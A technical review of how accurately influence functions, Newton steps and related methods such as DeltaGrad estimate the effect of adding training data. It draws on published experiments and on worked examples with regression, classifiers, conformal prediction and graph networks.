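*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) covers additions more directly, with a result for general example weights. Every example has a weight of 1 in the original fit, and that weight can then change to any real number. A weight of 0 removes the example and a weight of 2 adds a second copy. The paper uses the infinitesimal jackknife, the statistical name for the same first-order estimate.

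Their bound depends on a number δ, which limits how much the new weights can change the average gradient and the average Hessian anywhere in the allowed range of parameters. If δ is small enough, the estimate is within a constant times δ² of the retrained parameters. For k changed examples with bounded gradients and Hessians, δ is at most proportional to k/n, so doubling k quadruples the bound. Rubinstein and Hopkins find the same growth for large worst-case groups.

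The theorem starts from a fit in which every weight is 1, but it can also cover examples that were absent from that fit. This requires writing the original problem so that it includes each new example twice, once normally and once with the sign of its loss reversed. The two losses cancel, so the original fit doesn't change. Setting the weight of the reversed copy to 0 then adds the new example. The theorem allows this because it requires curvature only from the total loss, not from each term. Giordano and colleagues do not discuss this use, but it follows from their assumptions.

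They also say the estimate should fail when all the weight moves to the example with the largest gradient. Adding thousands of copies of one unusual example comes close to this. The constant in the bound also includes the number of parameters, so for a large model the bound may be far above the actual error.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) extends the approach to higher-order expansions. Its assumptions must hold for all weights near the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and its bounds scale poorly with the number of parameters.

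### Good rankings with the wrong sizes

In experiments on removal, Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that influence estimates for groups of examples can rank the groups well and still get the size of the effect wrong. They designed the experiments to make influence functions fail. For each of five datasets, with 1,800 to 55,000 examples, they built groups in seven ways: examples with similar values of one feature, clusters of similar inputs, clusters of similar gradients, random examples from one class, random examples from all classes, examples with strongly positive influence on a test loss, and examples with strongly negative influence on it.

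The estimates had high rank correlations with the results of retraining for a test prediction, a test loss and the loss on the removed examples. They were usually too small, except that they were not reliably so for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

The curvature of the test loss may explain the exception. Removing a group moves the parameters further than the first-order estimate predicts, which makes any change in the test loss larger. The test loss is also convex, which makes rises larger and falls smaller. Both errors therefore make the estimate too small when the loss rises, but they have opposite effects when it falls.

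Koh and colleagues also measured the Newton step's error separately. Its estimates were close to the results of retraining on most of the datasets where they computed it, though the error was larger on the diabetes data. So most of the first-order error came from ignoring how the removal itself changes the Hessian, rather than from curvature changing as the parameters move.

They could not fully explain why the estimates ranked groups so well. Their theory allowed the true effect to be many times the estimate for some groups and close to it for others. In synthetic data, they found groups for which the first-order estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. They also constructed an example where the rankings were poor even when each removed group consisted of copies of a single point, because the remaining data constrained the model's parameters strongly in some directions and barely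 in others.

Later work has focused more on the underestimation than on the rankings. Rubinstein and Hopkins found in 2025 that correcting each example's estimate for its leverage removes most of the underestimation, and *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) attributes the underestimation to interactions between data points and differences in their leverage. The rankings may be good because most examples in these datasets have similar leverages, in which case they could be less accurate for other data or other groups. When Heo and colleagues built groups of very similar examples for six pairs of datasets and models, the first-order rank correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero on the harder pairs.

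Groups whose members push the target in opposite directions cause a different problem. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the summed estimate treats a group as if one member could represent all the others. They measure the variation this leaves out and find that errors tend to be larger when there is more of it. In the regression with ten new examples in one direction and one in another, the first-order shift is (10, 4) and the true shift is (0.91, 2). If the target is the first parameter minus 2.5 times the second, the estimated effects cancel to zero, but retraining lowers the target by 4.09.

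Group size alone also does not reliably predict a group's effect. Koh and colleagues studied sentence pairs in which crowdworkers had written the second sentence, and found that the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict how much those examples affected test performance. For these groups, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across different kinds of text, lower than for the constructed groups.

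Koh and colleagues write in their discussion that the underestimation seen when removing a group becomes overestimation when adding one, but they don't report an experiment on addition. The algebra supports this claim for linear targets and similar examples. For a test loss, the claim is most likely to hold when the new data help, because overestimating the parameter shift and ignoring the target's curvature both exaggerate the benefit. When the new data hurt, the two errors partly cancel, and the estimate of the harm can be too low.

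### Guaranteed bounds

None of these results gives a developer a guaranteed range for a particular batch. Okumura and colleagues do, for linear classifiers with a convex loss and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² in the average loss. Suppose a developer adds a examples with summed gradient g_A and removes r examples with summed gradient g_R, with both gradients taken at the old parameters. Let

v = [(a − r)θ̂ + (g_A − g_R)/λ]/(n + a − r)

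The retrained parameters then lie inside a ball that has the segment from θ̂ to θ̂ − v as a diameter. The vector λv is the gradient of the new average loss at θ̂, and the penalty guarantees a curvature of at least λ everywhere, so the size of this gradient limits how far the minimum can be from θ̂.

For a test example with inputs x, the ball gives an interval of width ‖x‖ × ‖v‖ for the retrained score. Computing the interval takes on the order of (a + r)d operations, regardless of the number of old examples.

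Okumura and colleagues measured the intervals on a toy dataset with 1,000 examples and on larger datasets. The table includes results for one of the larger datasets, a9a, which has 32,561 examples and 123 inputs. These results are for logistic regression with λ = 0.01.

| Share of examples changed | Toy data: test classes settled | a9a: width of each coefficient's interval | a9a: test classes settled |
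|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 0.019 | 98.9% |
| 0.5% | 10 of 10 | about 0.045 (interpolated) | – |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 0.066 | 96.5% |

Changing ten times as many examples made the intervals only about 3.4 times as wide on a9a, and between 3.1 and 3.3 times as wide on the other three datasets. These ratios are close to √10, probably because the gradients of the changed examples partly cancelled out. A batch whose gradients point in similar directions would widen the intervals more nearly in proportion to its size.

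Computing bounds on the coefficients instead of updating the classifier saves the most time on big datasets. The largest dataset had over 8 million examples and over 20 million inputs. With λ = 0.01 and 1% of its examples changed, computing the bounds took 0.36 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for updating the classifier.

The intervals are narrow partly because the penalty is strong. On a9a, with 1% of the examples changed, the coefficient intervals widened from 0.0007 at λ = 1 to 0.0065 at λ = 0.1 and 0.066 at λ = 0.01. Koh and colleagues chose penalties by cross-validation, and for five of their six datasets the chosen values were between 0.0001 and 0.001 on the same scale. At those strengths the intervals could be 10 to 100 times as wide as at 0.01, and an interval several units wide barely constrains the coefficient.

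### New data unlike the old

The 1 + k/n rule fails badly when the new examples add curvature where the old data have little. Suppose a feature in the regression is zero in all 1,000 old examples and the total penalty is 0.1. If we add k copies of an example where that feature is 1, the first-order estimate is too large by a factor of 1 + 10k. Ten copies are 1% of the old data, so the rule gives a factor of 1.01, but the actual factor is 101. More examples like the old ones would not help, because the feature would be zero in those too.

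Okumura and colleagues' bound also applies to squared error, since its proof requires only convexity, but it is of little use in this case. If the penalty is part of the average loss and λ = 0.0001, the bound places the coefficient between 0 and 9.99 after one copy is added. The retrained value is 0.91, and the first-order estimate is 10. The old data contribute no curvature, so the first-order formula divides by the penalty alone, which puts the estimate at about the upper end of the interval.

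Shifted inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. In a linear regression with an intercept and one input, suppose k added examples all lie D standard deviations from the old average. Each has a leverage of about (1 + D²)/n, so the estimate overshoots by a factor of about 1 + (1 + D²)k/n.

| Distance from the old average | k/n = 0.01 | k/n = 0.1 | k/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
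| 1 standard deviation | 1.02 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.10 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 10 standard deviations | 2.01 | 11.1 | 102 |

Adding 1% more data at ten standard deviations therefore produces the same relative error as doubling the dataset with typical examples.

The Newton step can also fail when the added examples belong to a new class. If the classifier has no output for that class, there is no parameter to shift and the formula doesn't apply. Suppose instead that a classifier consists of a single log-odds θ for a class that never occurs in its 1,000 training examples. Without a penalty, θ would decrease without limit. With a total penalty of ½θ², it settles at −5.25, which gives the class a probability of 0.5%. The developer then adds 100 examples of the class.

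| Method | Estimated log-odds | Probability of the new class |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 10.75 | 99.998% |
| Newton step | 9.52 | 99.993% |
| Retraining | −2.28 | 9.3% |

The old model is almost certain that the class will not occur, so each new example has a gradient close to −1, nearly the largest possible in magnitude. But the logistic loss has little curvature where the model is that confident, so both the old and new examples have little curvature at θ = −5.25. The curvature rises steeply as the parameter moves, and the Newton step doesn't account for this. Shifted inputs can cause the same failure if the old model is confidently wrong about them.

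### Why removal doesn't fail this way

With convex losses, the summed curvature of a group of removed examples cannot exceed H in any direction, just as the leverage of a single example already in the data has an upper limit. For a quadratic loss, the first-order estimate of the shift is therefore never longer than the true shift, with length measured using H. The curvature of added examples has no such limit, so the estimated shift can be too long by any factor.

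For the classifier with the new class, the first-order estimate is too large for addition and too small for removal, even though both compare the same two models. Adding the 100 examples raises the log-odds by 2.97, but the estimate is a rise of 16.0, more than five times the true change. Removing the same examples from the retrained model lowers the log-odds by 2.97, but the estimate is a fall of 0.97, about a third of the true change. The removal estimate uses curvature from a model already trained on the new class.

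### Detecting a bad estimate

Leverage can identify unfamiliar inputs before any update. In linear regression, the error in the first-order estimate of the shift is at most the true shift times the sum of the new examples' leverages, with lengths again measured using H. If the leverages sum to 0.05, the error is at most 5% of the true shift. A large sum doesn't necessarily mean a large error, because it can come from many examples that spread their curvature over different directions. For k typical examples, the sum is about kd/n, but the relative error may be only about k/n.

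In the new-class example, leverage does not indicate a problem. Each added example has a leverage of only about 0.0008, for a sum of 0.08, because leverage in a logistic model depends on the curvature at the old parameters, which is nearly zero here.

The gradient of the new total loss after the update is a better test, because it is zero at the true minimum. For a quadratic loss, a first-order update leaves a gradient of −H_A H⁻¹g_A. When the new examples have the same average curvature as the old ones, this equals −(k/n)g_A, so the ratio of its size to that of the original gradient is the relative overshoot. In the dataset of 100 numbers, adding 100 values of +10 gives a gradient of −1,000 at the old mean and +1,000 at the first-order estimate. The ratio is 1, so the estimated shift is double the true shift.

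In the new-class example, the gradient goes from −99 before the update to about +1,011 after it. It changes sign and becomes ten times as large, so the update went far past the minimum. The gradient after the Newton step is about +1,009, so the same test detects that failure too.

Okumura and colleagues use the remaining gradient to bound the error of the estimate. If the gradient of the new average loss has length G at the estimated parameters, the retrained parameters are at most G/λ away. In the new-class example, the bound is about 1,011, while the true distance is 13. The bound is far too loose to correct the estimate, but a value that large is a clear reason to retrain.

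Computing the remaining gradient usually takes one pass through the old and new data, which is much less computation than retraining. This gradient is a fair test of the update only if the original training had reached a minimum, since otherwise part of it was there before the update. Giordano and colleagues had this problem when clustering gene-expression data. Some common optimisers stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and the first-order estimates did not work well there. With a second-order optimiser, the estimates matched refitting considerably better.

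## Accuracy measured when examples were added

Few researchers have checked an addition estimate by retraining with the new examples, although this takes no more computation than the same test for removal. The closest comparison comes from conformal prediction, which requires adding examples.

### Why full conformal prediction needs so many refits

In conformal prediction, the user chooses an error rate ε, such as 0.1, and the method produces a set of plausible labels for a test input that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets are larger. The guarantee requires only that the training examples and the test example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

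The full version of the method gets this guarantee by treating the test example exactly like the training examples. Models usually fit their own training data better than new data, so the comparison would be unfair if the test example alone were new to the model. Nobody knows the test example's label, so the method tries each possible label in turn. For each one, it

1. adds the test input with that label to the n training examples;
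2. leaves out each of the n + 1 examples in turn, trains a model on the rest, and records the loss on the omitted example as its score;
3. calculates a p-value, which is the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the test example's;
4. includes the label in the set if the p-value is above ε.

A wrong label usually gives the test example an unusually high score. Few other examples score as high, so the p-value is low and the prediction set excludes the label.

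With 1,000 training examples, two possible labels and 100 test inputs, the procedure trains about 200,000 models. Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions*, ran it at this size for a logistic regression with 50 input features. The run took about five days, or roughly two seconds per model. Their approximation, which trains one model and estimates the rest, took less than an hour.

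### One example in, another out

The approximation replaces each refit with two influence terms. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example zᵢ at the original parameters, and let g be the gradient for the test example with its candidate label. Then

score of zᵢ ≈ ℓᵢ − (1/n) ∇ℓᵢᵀH⁻¹g + (1/n) ∇ℓᵢᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

The middle term adds the test example and the last term removes zᵢ. Abad and colleagues call this the direct approach. In their indirect approach, they use the same two influence terms to shift the parameters and then compute the actual loss on zᵢ at the shifted parameters.

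A score can be accurate even when its addition term is not, because the errors in the addition and removal terms can cancel. The earlier observations 2, 4 and 9 show this when the new observation is also 9. For the score of the 2, the first-order estimate is that adding the second 9 raises the mean by 1.33 and removing the 2 raises it by 1, which gives a mean of 7.33. The exact mean of 4, 9 and 9 is also 7.33, but adding the 9 actually raises the mean by only 1, and then removing the 2 raises it by 1.33. The estimate overstates the addition by exactly as much as it understates the removal, because the new observation adds the same curvature that the old one takes away. In a model with more parameters, the errors cancel only partially unless the two examples have the same curvature.

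An "ordinary" version of full conformal prediction skips the removal and trains one model per candidate label on all n + 1 examples. Its influence approximation has only the addition term, so it would be a cleaner test of adding data. However, Abad and colleagues report their comparisons with exact refits for the version that also removes an example.

### The error bound

Abad and colleagues prove that the error in each score is at most a constant divided by n if the loss is smooth and the Hessian stays safely invertible. For the direct approach, the proof also relies on a conjecture that it is never less accurate than the indirect approach when the loss is convex and differentiable. In their simulations with logistic regression, the direct approach was always closer to the exact scores, but the difference between the two approaches shrank as n grew.

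The conjecture is false in general. In the example above, the exact score of the 2 is ½(7.33 − 2)² = 14.2. The indirect approach gives exactly this value, but the direct approach gives 4.5 + 4 + 3 = 11.5. The bound doesn't depend on the conjecture. The two approaches differ by about half the curvature of the loss times the squared shift, and this difference shrinks as 1/n² if the gradients and curvatures of individual examples are bounded.

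A rate of 1/n may also be weaker than it sounds. When gradients are bounded, adding one example moves the parameters by an amount of order 1/n, so an error bound of the same order would not show that the estimate is more accurate than assuming no change. The proof relies on a theorem by Giordano and colleagues, which gives an error that falls as 1/n² when gradients are bounded. Abad and colleagues get the slower rate because they allow the largest gradient to grow with √n.

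Their proof treats adding the test example as the reverse of removing it. It starts from a model trained with the example and bounds the error in estimating the effect of removal. The algorithm instead computes its estimate from the model trained without the example, and in linear regression the two estimates differ by a factor of (1 + h)². If leverage falls in proportion to 1/n, this difference does not change the rate. For a test point with high leverage, however, the bound gives little assurance that the algorithm's estimate is accurate.

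A second theorem is about the strength of the penalty, and says that a stronger penalty makes the approximation better. It simply assumes that the addition term is accurate and bounds only the error from removal. (The printed limits are also the wrong way round. Under the paper's sign convention, an example's influence on its own loss is negative, which puts the lower limit above the upper one.)

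### A gap of less than 0.001

Abad and colleagues compared the approximation with exact refits, using logistic regressions fitted to two classes of points generated from four Gaussian clusters, and averaged the results over 100 test points. The exact and approximate p-values differed by less than 0.001 with 600 training examples and negligibly with 10,000. At ε = 0.1, the two methods had the same error rate with more than 500 training examples. The errors in the scores were larger with more input features and smaller with a stronger penalty.

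An average gap below 0.001 is a very close match, because with 600 training examples a p-value can change only in steps of 1/601, or about 0.0017. At least 40% of the p-values must therefore have matched exactly.

Part of the reason is that one new example among 600 changes very little. In a linear regression with 50 Gaussian inputs, adding one example typically moves the prediction for another by about 1% of the new example's residual. The first-order estimate overshoots that movement by about 9%, so its error is only about 0.1% of the residual. Abad and colleagues don't report the p-value gap with the addition term left out, so it is hard to know how much the term contributed.

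The exact method would have taken too long to run on real data, so the experiments on images and census records measured the size of the label sets and how often they missed the true label. For five CIFAR-10 models with an allowed error rate of 20%, the actual rate was between 18% and 21%. Each figure comes from 100 test images, so its standard error is about four percentage points, too large to reveal a moderate failure. The sets were usually smaller than those from split conformal prediction, which avoids refitting by reserving part of the data for calibration. Smaller sets are useful, but they don't show whether the estimated refits match real ones.

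### Getting the guarantee back

The coverage guarantee no longer applies automatically once estimates replace the refits. *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) recovers the guarantee for kernel methods. An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is a space of functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs. Each model in the paper is the function in such a space that minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the function's size.

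Regression models predict real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidate labels. With squared error, an explicit formula covers all of them at once, but no such formula is known for most other losses, including several designed to resist outliers.

The approximate region always contains the region that exact refitting would give, so it covers the true value at least as often. Whenever a training example's score might be higher than the test example's, we count it as higher. For example, we do this if the training score is between 2.8 and 3.2 and the test score is between 3.0 and 3.2. The approximate p-value is therefore never below the exact one, and we never exclude a label that exact refitting would keep.

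A bad estimate would then make the region larger rather than make it miss the true value. An earlier method based on stability bounds also produced a region that contained the exact one, but gave no limit on how much larger it could be. Razafindrakoto and colleagues bound this excess too, and use influence functions to tighten the region when the loss and the score are smooth enough. The guarantee holds because they bound the error of the estimates, so the estimates don't have to be especially accurate.

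### Coverage as an indirect test

*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* uses a Newton-type step to estimate the effect of adding an example to a neural network's training data. The parameter shift has the same form as in linear regression, H⁻¹φe/(1 + h), except that φ is the gradient of the network's output instead of the inputs. The residual e is a linear function of the candidate label, and so are the other residuals once the network's outputs are approximated linearly. The method can therefore solve for the labels at which a comparison between residuals changes, instead of trying a grid of values.

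The main experiments measure the intervals' width and their coverage, which is how often they contain the true value. Exact full conformal prediction has guaranteed coverage, so a clear shortfall is evidence that the estimated refits differ from real ones. On three datasets of 308 to 768 examples, coverage was acceptable at every level, and the intervals were nearly always the narrowest of any method with acceptable coverage. On protein data with 45,730 examples, intervals meant to cover 90% of cases covered 87.5%, and those meant to cover 95% covered 93.0%.

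One variant trained the network on half the data and applied the linear formulas to the other half. It covered 89.8% and 94.9% of the protein cases. The formulas are exact for the linearised network in this variant, so treating the original network as linear and fully trained is a likely source of the shortfall.

The same study compared its intervals with those of the first-order method of Abad and colleagues on energy data from 768 buildings. The 90% intervals had an average width of 1.47 with the Newton-type addition and 1.71 with the first-order method, with similar coverage (88.3% and 87.4%). Part of the difference may come from the grid of candidate labels that the first-order method needs for regression.

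### DeltaGrad: correcting the whole training path

An influence function takes one step from the trained model. DeltaGrad, the method of Wu and colleagues, instead repeats the whole training run with the new examples included. To make this faster than ordinary retraining, it stores the parameters wₜ and the average gradient ∇F(wₜ) at every step of the original run.

Let w′ₜ be the parameters on the new path. Retraining would need the average gradient of the n old examples at w′ₜ, which takes a pass through the old data. DeltaGrad estimates it from the stored values:

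∇F(w′ₜ) ≈ ∇F(wₜ) + Bₜ(w′ₜ − wₜ)

where Bₜ approximates the Hessian. It comes from L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique that infers curvature from how the gradient changed over a few earlier steps. For r added examples and learning rate η, the next point on the path is then

w′ₜ₊₁ = w′ₜ − η/(n + r) × [n × (estimated old gradient) + sum of the new examples' gradients at w′ₜ]

DeltaGrad computes the new examples' gradients exactly at every step. As the model learns from these examples, their effect on the updates shrinks, as it does in retraining but not in an influence estimate. DeltaGrad approximates only the old data's gradients, and it limits the error by computing the full gradient at every step early in training and once every few steps after that.

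Wu and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses and full-batch gradient descent, the remaining error becomes small relative to r/n, which is roughly the size of the real change. For training on random batches of B examples, the bound has another term involving 1/B^(1/4). The experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, used batches of 10,200 examples, so 1/B^(1/4) was about 0.1, while r/n was at most 0.01. The method's error in practice was much smaller than this bound would suggest.

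The DeltaGrad experiments simulated adding data by removing random examples from a dataset, training on the rest, and then putting the removed examples back. They compared DeltaGrad's parameters with those from full retraining for logistic regression on four datasets. When up to 1% of the data was added or deleted at once, the distance between the two sets of parameters was below 0.0001 and at most a tenth of the distance that retraining had moved the parameters. DeltaGrad was 1.6 to 6.5 times faster than retraining.

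They also made 100 changes one after another, updating the model each time. The table gives the distance from the original model to the retrained one, then the distance from DeltaGrad's model to the retrained one.

| Dataset | Change | Real change | Remaining error | Error ÷ real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 added | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5% |
| MNIST | 100 deleted | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8% |
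| Forest cover | 100 added | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25% |
| Forest cover | 100 deleted | 7.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.29% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 100 added | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 100 deleted | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8% |
| RCV1 (news text) | 100 added | 0.0122 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03% |
| RCV1 (news text) | 100 deleted | 0.0119 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03% |

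Addition and deletion were about equally accurate, but these changes were too small to show much difference between them. One hundred examples are 0.17% of MNIST, so for examples with typical curvature, the 1 + k/n rule predicts errors of 0.17% in opposite directions. DeltaGrad also corrects for the new examples' curvature, which is the main source of the difference between addition and deletion.

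The added examples were drawn at random from the same dataset, so they resembled the old data as closely as new data could. The experiment therefore doesn't test the estimates on unfamiliar examples. When training uses random batches, Wu and colleagues retrain with the same batches as before, apart from the changed examples. This makes the test easier because it removes the usual variation between training runs from the comparison.

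Retraining and DeltaGrad gave nearly the same test accuracy. After the 100 additions to MNIST, both scored 87.548%. Even when 1% of the data was added at once, their accuracies differed by at most 0.002 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also tried a network with one hidden layer of 300 units on MNIST. Its loss isn't convex, so they computed exact gradients for the first quarter of training, for every second step after that, and wherever a check for local convexity failed. At least 62.5% of the steps therefore used exact gradients, which limits the speed-up to about 1.6 times, and the actual speed-up was about 1.4 times.

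### The IP-adding study

*How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?*, a course project by Yang, Pani and Zhang at the University of Hong Kong, calls the first-order addition estimate "IP-adding". The experiment starts with a logistic regression trained on 4,152 film-review texts and uses the estimate to choose which of another 2,768 to add.

| Added to the original data | Test accuracy |
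|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4% |
| All 2,768 candidates | 62.7% |
| 60% of them, chosen by IP-adding | 64.4% |
| 10% of them, chosen by IP-adding | 63.0% |
| 1% of them, chosen by expected flips | 61.3% |

The first three IP-adding methods beat random selection on validation data, and on the test set the best of them beat using all the candidates. But the study reports only accuracy after retraining. It doesn't compare the estimated changes in predictions with the actual changes, so it can't show whether IP-adding estimates the size of an effect accurately.

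The estimated sizes are likely to be wrong here. Adding 60% of the candidates means adding about 1,660 examples, or 40% of the original training set, which would make the first-order estimate about 40% too large even for typical examples. The overshoot could be far larger because the inputs are word counts, and some of the new texts probably contain words that never appear in the old ones. Those words act like the feature that was always zero in the earlier regression.

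The printed selection algorithm doesn't match its description in the text, either. It adds the size of every predicted change for validation texts that the model scores below the threshold and subtracts it for those above. It ignores both the direction of the change and the true label. The code used to produce the results presumably does something else.

### Inserting edges into a graph

In *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) plot predicted effects against measured ones for both inserting and deleting edges, the links between items in a graph. A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, or nodes, such as research papers connected by citations. It combines each node's own features with information passed along its edges. Inserting an edge connects existing nodes, so the number of training examples stays the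 same.

The estimate needs two parts. Changing an edge alters the losses of the training nodes, which shifts the parameters. The formula for this shift is much like the one for correcting a label, since it subtracts the gradients on the original graph from those on the edited graph. Changing an edge also changes the information that reaches each node, so predictions would change even if the parameters stayed fixed. Heo and colleagues found that the two effects were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so leaving out either would give a poor estimate.

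(Concept bottleneck models raise a similar problem. They predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from the concepts. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for new data that shifts the concept predictor, shifts the label predictor, and then corrects the label predictor for the changed concepts. The paper presents the formula as a Newton step, but it uses the old model's inverse Hessian, so it is a first-order estimate.)

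For a four-layer network on Cora, a citation dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured effects reached 0.95. It was above 0.8 for other datasets and network types. Heo and colleagues also inserted 10, 20 and 100 edges at once and predicted the change in validation loss. The correlation was still 0.84 with 100 edges, about 2% of the graph's edges, but the predictions became less accurate as more edges were added. They attribute the decline to larger parameter shifts, which a first-order estimate approximates less well.

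For these correlations, Heo and colleagues measured the "actual" effect by fine-tuning the trained model rather than retraining it from scratch. The fine-tuning objective rewards fitting the edited graph and penalises changes to the parameters and outputs. They derived their influence function from the same objective, so the test shows that the linear approximation works for a small, restrained update, which is easier to predict than the outcome of a new training run.

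The comparison with an older method is also uneven because the two were tested against different standards. The older method's estimates had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 on two measures of how information spreads through the network, but they were compared with a model retrained on the edited graph from the original starting parameters. We don't know how well the new estimates would have done against that standard.

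In another experiment, Heo and colleagues trained models on graphs with edits chosen to lower the validation loss. Test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora, with smaller gains on two other citation datasets. As in the IP-adding study, this shows that the estimates can be used to pick useful changes, but not that they predict the size of the benefit.

### The direct evidence side by side

| Study | Model | Amount added | Measure | Result |
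|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | Logistic regression, synthetic data | 1 test example to 600, with 1 removed | Gap between estimated and exact p-values | Below 0.001 |
| *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* | Small neural network, protein data | 1 test example | Coverage of 90% intervals | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Logistic regression, four datasets | Up to 1% at once | Distance from retrained parameters | Below 0.0001 |
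| Wu and colleagues | Logistic regression, MNIST | 100 examples, one at a time | Remaining error ÷ real change | 3.5% |
| *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* | Logistic regression, film reviews | About 1,660 examples to 4,152 | Test accuracy only | 64.4%, against 62.7% with all candidates |
| Heo and colleagues | Four-layer graph network, Cora | 100 edges | Correlation with fine-tuned models | 0.84 |

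Only Abad and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compare their estimates with models retrained on added examples, and neither tests the plain first-order estimate for addition on its own. Abad and colleagues combine it with a removal, and Wu and colleagues use a method that recomputes the new examples' gradients throughout training. For removal, Koh and colleagues retrained models thousands of times, leaving out a different group of examples each time. Addition has not been tested on that scale, and evidence is scarcest for new data unlike the old, where the errors should be largest according to the algebra.

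## Long sequences of additions and removals

Most models in use are updated repeatedly as new records arrive and people ask for old ones to be deleted, so each update starts from a model that earlier updates have already changed. DeltaGrad's models stayed close to retrained ones through 100 successive changes, but the method needs the full history of the original training run. Errors can build up from one update to the next in methods that store less of that history.

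### Keeping the expansion point, moving it or refitting

An influence function uses the gradients and curvature at one set of parameters, called the expansion point. When training data is added and removed many times, a developer can keep the expansion point at the original model and sum all the first-order shifts, move it after each update and take a Newton step from the new point, or refit the model periodically and use influence estimates between refits.

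Suppose the coin model starts with 50 heads and 50 tails, and 200 heads then arrive in 20 batches of ten.

| Policy | Final log-odds |
|---|---|
| Sum of first-order shifts from the original model | 4.00 |
| First-order shifts with a refit after every 50 heads, just before the last refit | 1.64 |
| Newton step for each batch, using only the new batch's gradient | 1.59 |
| Newton step for each batch, using the gradient of all the data | 1.61 |
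| Retraining | 1.61 |

When the shifts are computed at the original point, every batch raises the estimated log-odds by 0.2, no matter how many heads came before it. The error depends only on how the current dataset differs from the original one, so the order and number of updates don't matter. The shifts from adding an example and later removing it cancel exactly. Errors also cancel when an example is replaced by another with the same curvature. For the mean of a fixed-length moving window, the summed shifts therefore stay exact however long the window has been moving.

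Moving the point keeps each step short, but each Newton step still ends slightly away from the minimum, so the gradients of the data so far no longer sum to zero. The usual formula assumes that they do, and in this example the resulting errors add up to 0.018. Including the leftover gradient in the next step corrects nearly all of this, but requires a pass through the old data. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because recursive least squares is exact and accumulates only rounding errors.

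A refit sets the error back to zero. Just before the four refits in the example, the estimates are too high by 0.31, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03. These errors shrink because the 50 heads added between refits are a smaller share of the data each time. Refitting after a given percentage of growth therefore makes more sense than refitting after a given number of examples. By the 1 + k/n rule, refitting whenever the data have grown by 10% limits the overshoot to about 10% of the shift since the last refit, at least for typical examples. Growing from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples would then take about 72 refits, compared with 9,990 when refitting after every 100 examples.

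### The remaining gradient

The gradient left after an update can reveal a bad estimate. Close to the minimum, multiplying it by the inverse Hessian also gives roughly the remaining distance. For the Newton steps that ended at 1.59, the gradient is −0.76 and the curvature is 42.2, which correctly puts the minimum 0.018 away. Far from the minimum, the calculation is unreliable. At 4.00, the gradient is 44.6 and the curvature is only 5.3, which gives a distance of 8.4 when the true distance is 2.4.

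Guo and colleagues use the remaining gradient to bound how errors accumulate when they remove examples one after another from a regularised linear classifier. Suppose earlier updates have left a gradient u. Subtracting the linear term uᵀθ from the loss makes the current parameters an exact minimum of the adjusted loss without changing the curvature. The next Newton step therefore adds no more to the remaining gradient than a step from a perfectly trained model could. If one removal leaves a gradient of length at most ε′, then T removals leave a gradient of length at most Tε′.

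Removing m examples in a single step makes the bound grow with m² rather than m, because the method computes the Hessian only once. For 100 removals, the bound is about 100 times the single-removal bound if the examples are removed one at a time and about 10,000 times if they are removed together. The same algebra works for adding examples with convex losses. In the coin model, one Newton step for all 200 heads gives 1.33, while 20 smaller steps give 1.59.

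### Renewable estimation

Computing the remaining gradient requires the old data, which many data streams don't keep. Luo and Song (2020), in *Renewable estimation and incremental inference in generalized linear models with streaming data*, update models such as logistic regression from a short summary of the past. When batch b arrives, they minimise

½(θ − θ_{b−1})ᵀ J (θ − θ_{b−1}) + L_b(θ)

where θ_{b−1} is the previous estimate, L_b is the summed loss on the new batch, and J is the sum of the old batches' Hessians. Each of those Hessians comes from the estimate made when its batch arrived, and the method never recomputes it. The quadratic replaces all the old data, while the new batch keeps its actual loss. After the fit, the method adds the new batch's Hessian to J and discards the batch.

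For linear regression, this is recursive least squares in batches, so it is exact. For other models, the summary is a p × p matrix and a vector of p parameters. Luo and Song's largest test has 200,000 observations of 2,500 inputs, so the matrix has 6.25 million entries, compared with 500 million values in the data.

Earlier online estimators worked only for a limited number of batches. One of them, the cumulative estimating equation, fits each batch separately and averages the results, weighted by curvature. A logistic regression fitted to a small batch has a systematic error, or bias, and averaging more batches reduces only the random error. The proofs therefore required the number of batches to grow more slowly than the cube root of the batch size, which is less than five for batches of 100. A corrected version has less bias but needs the same condition.

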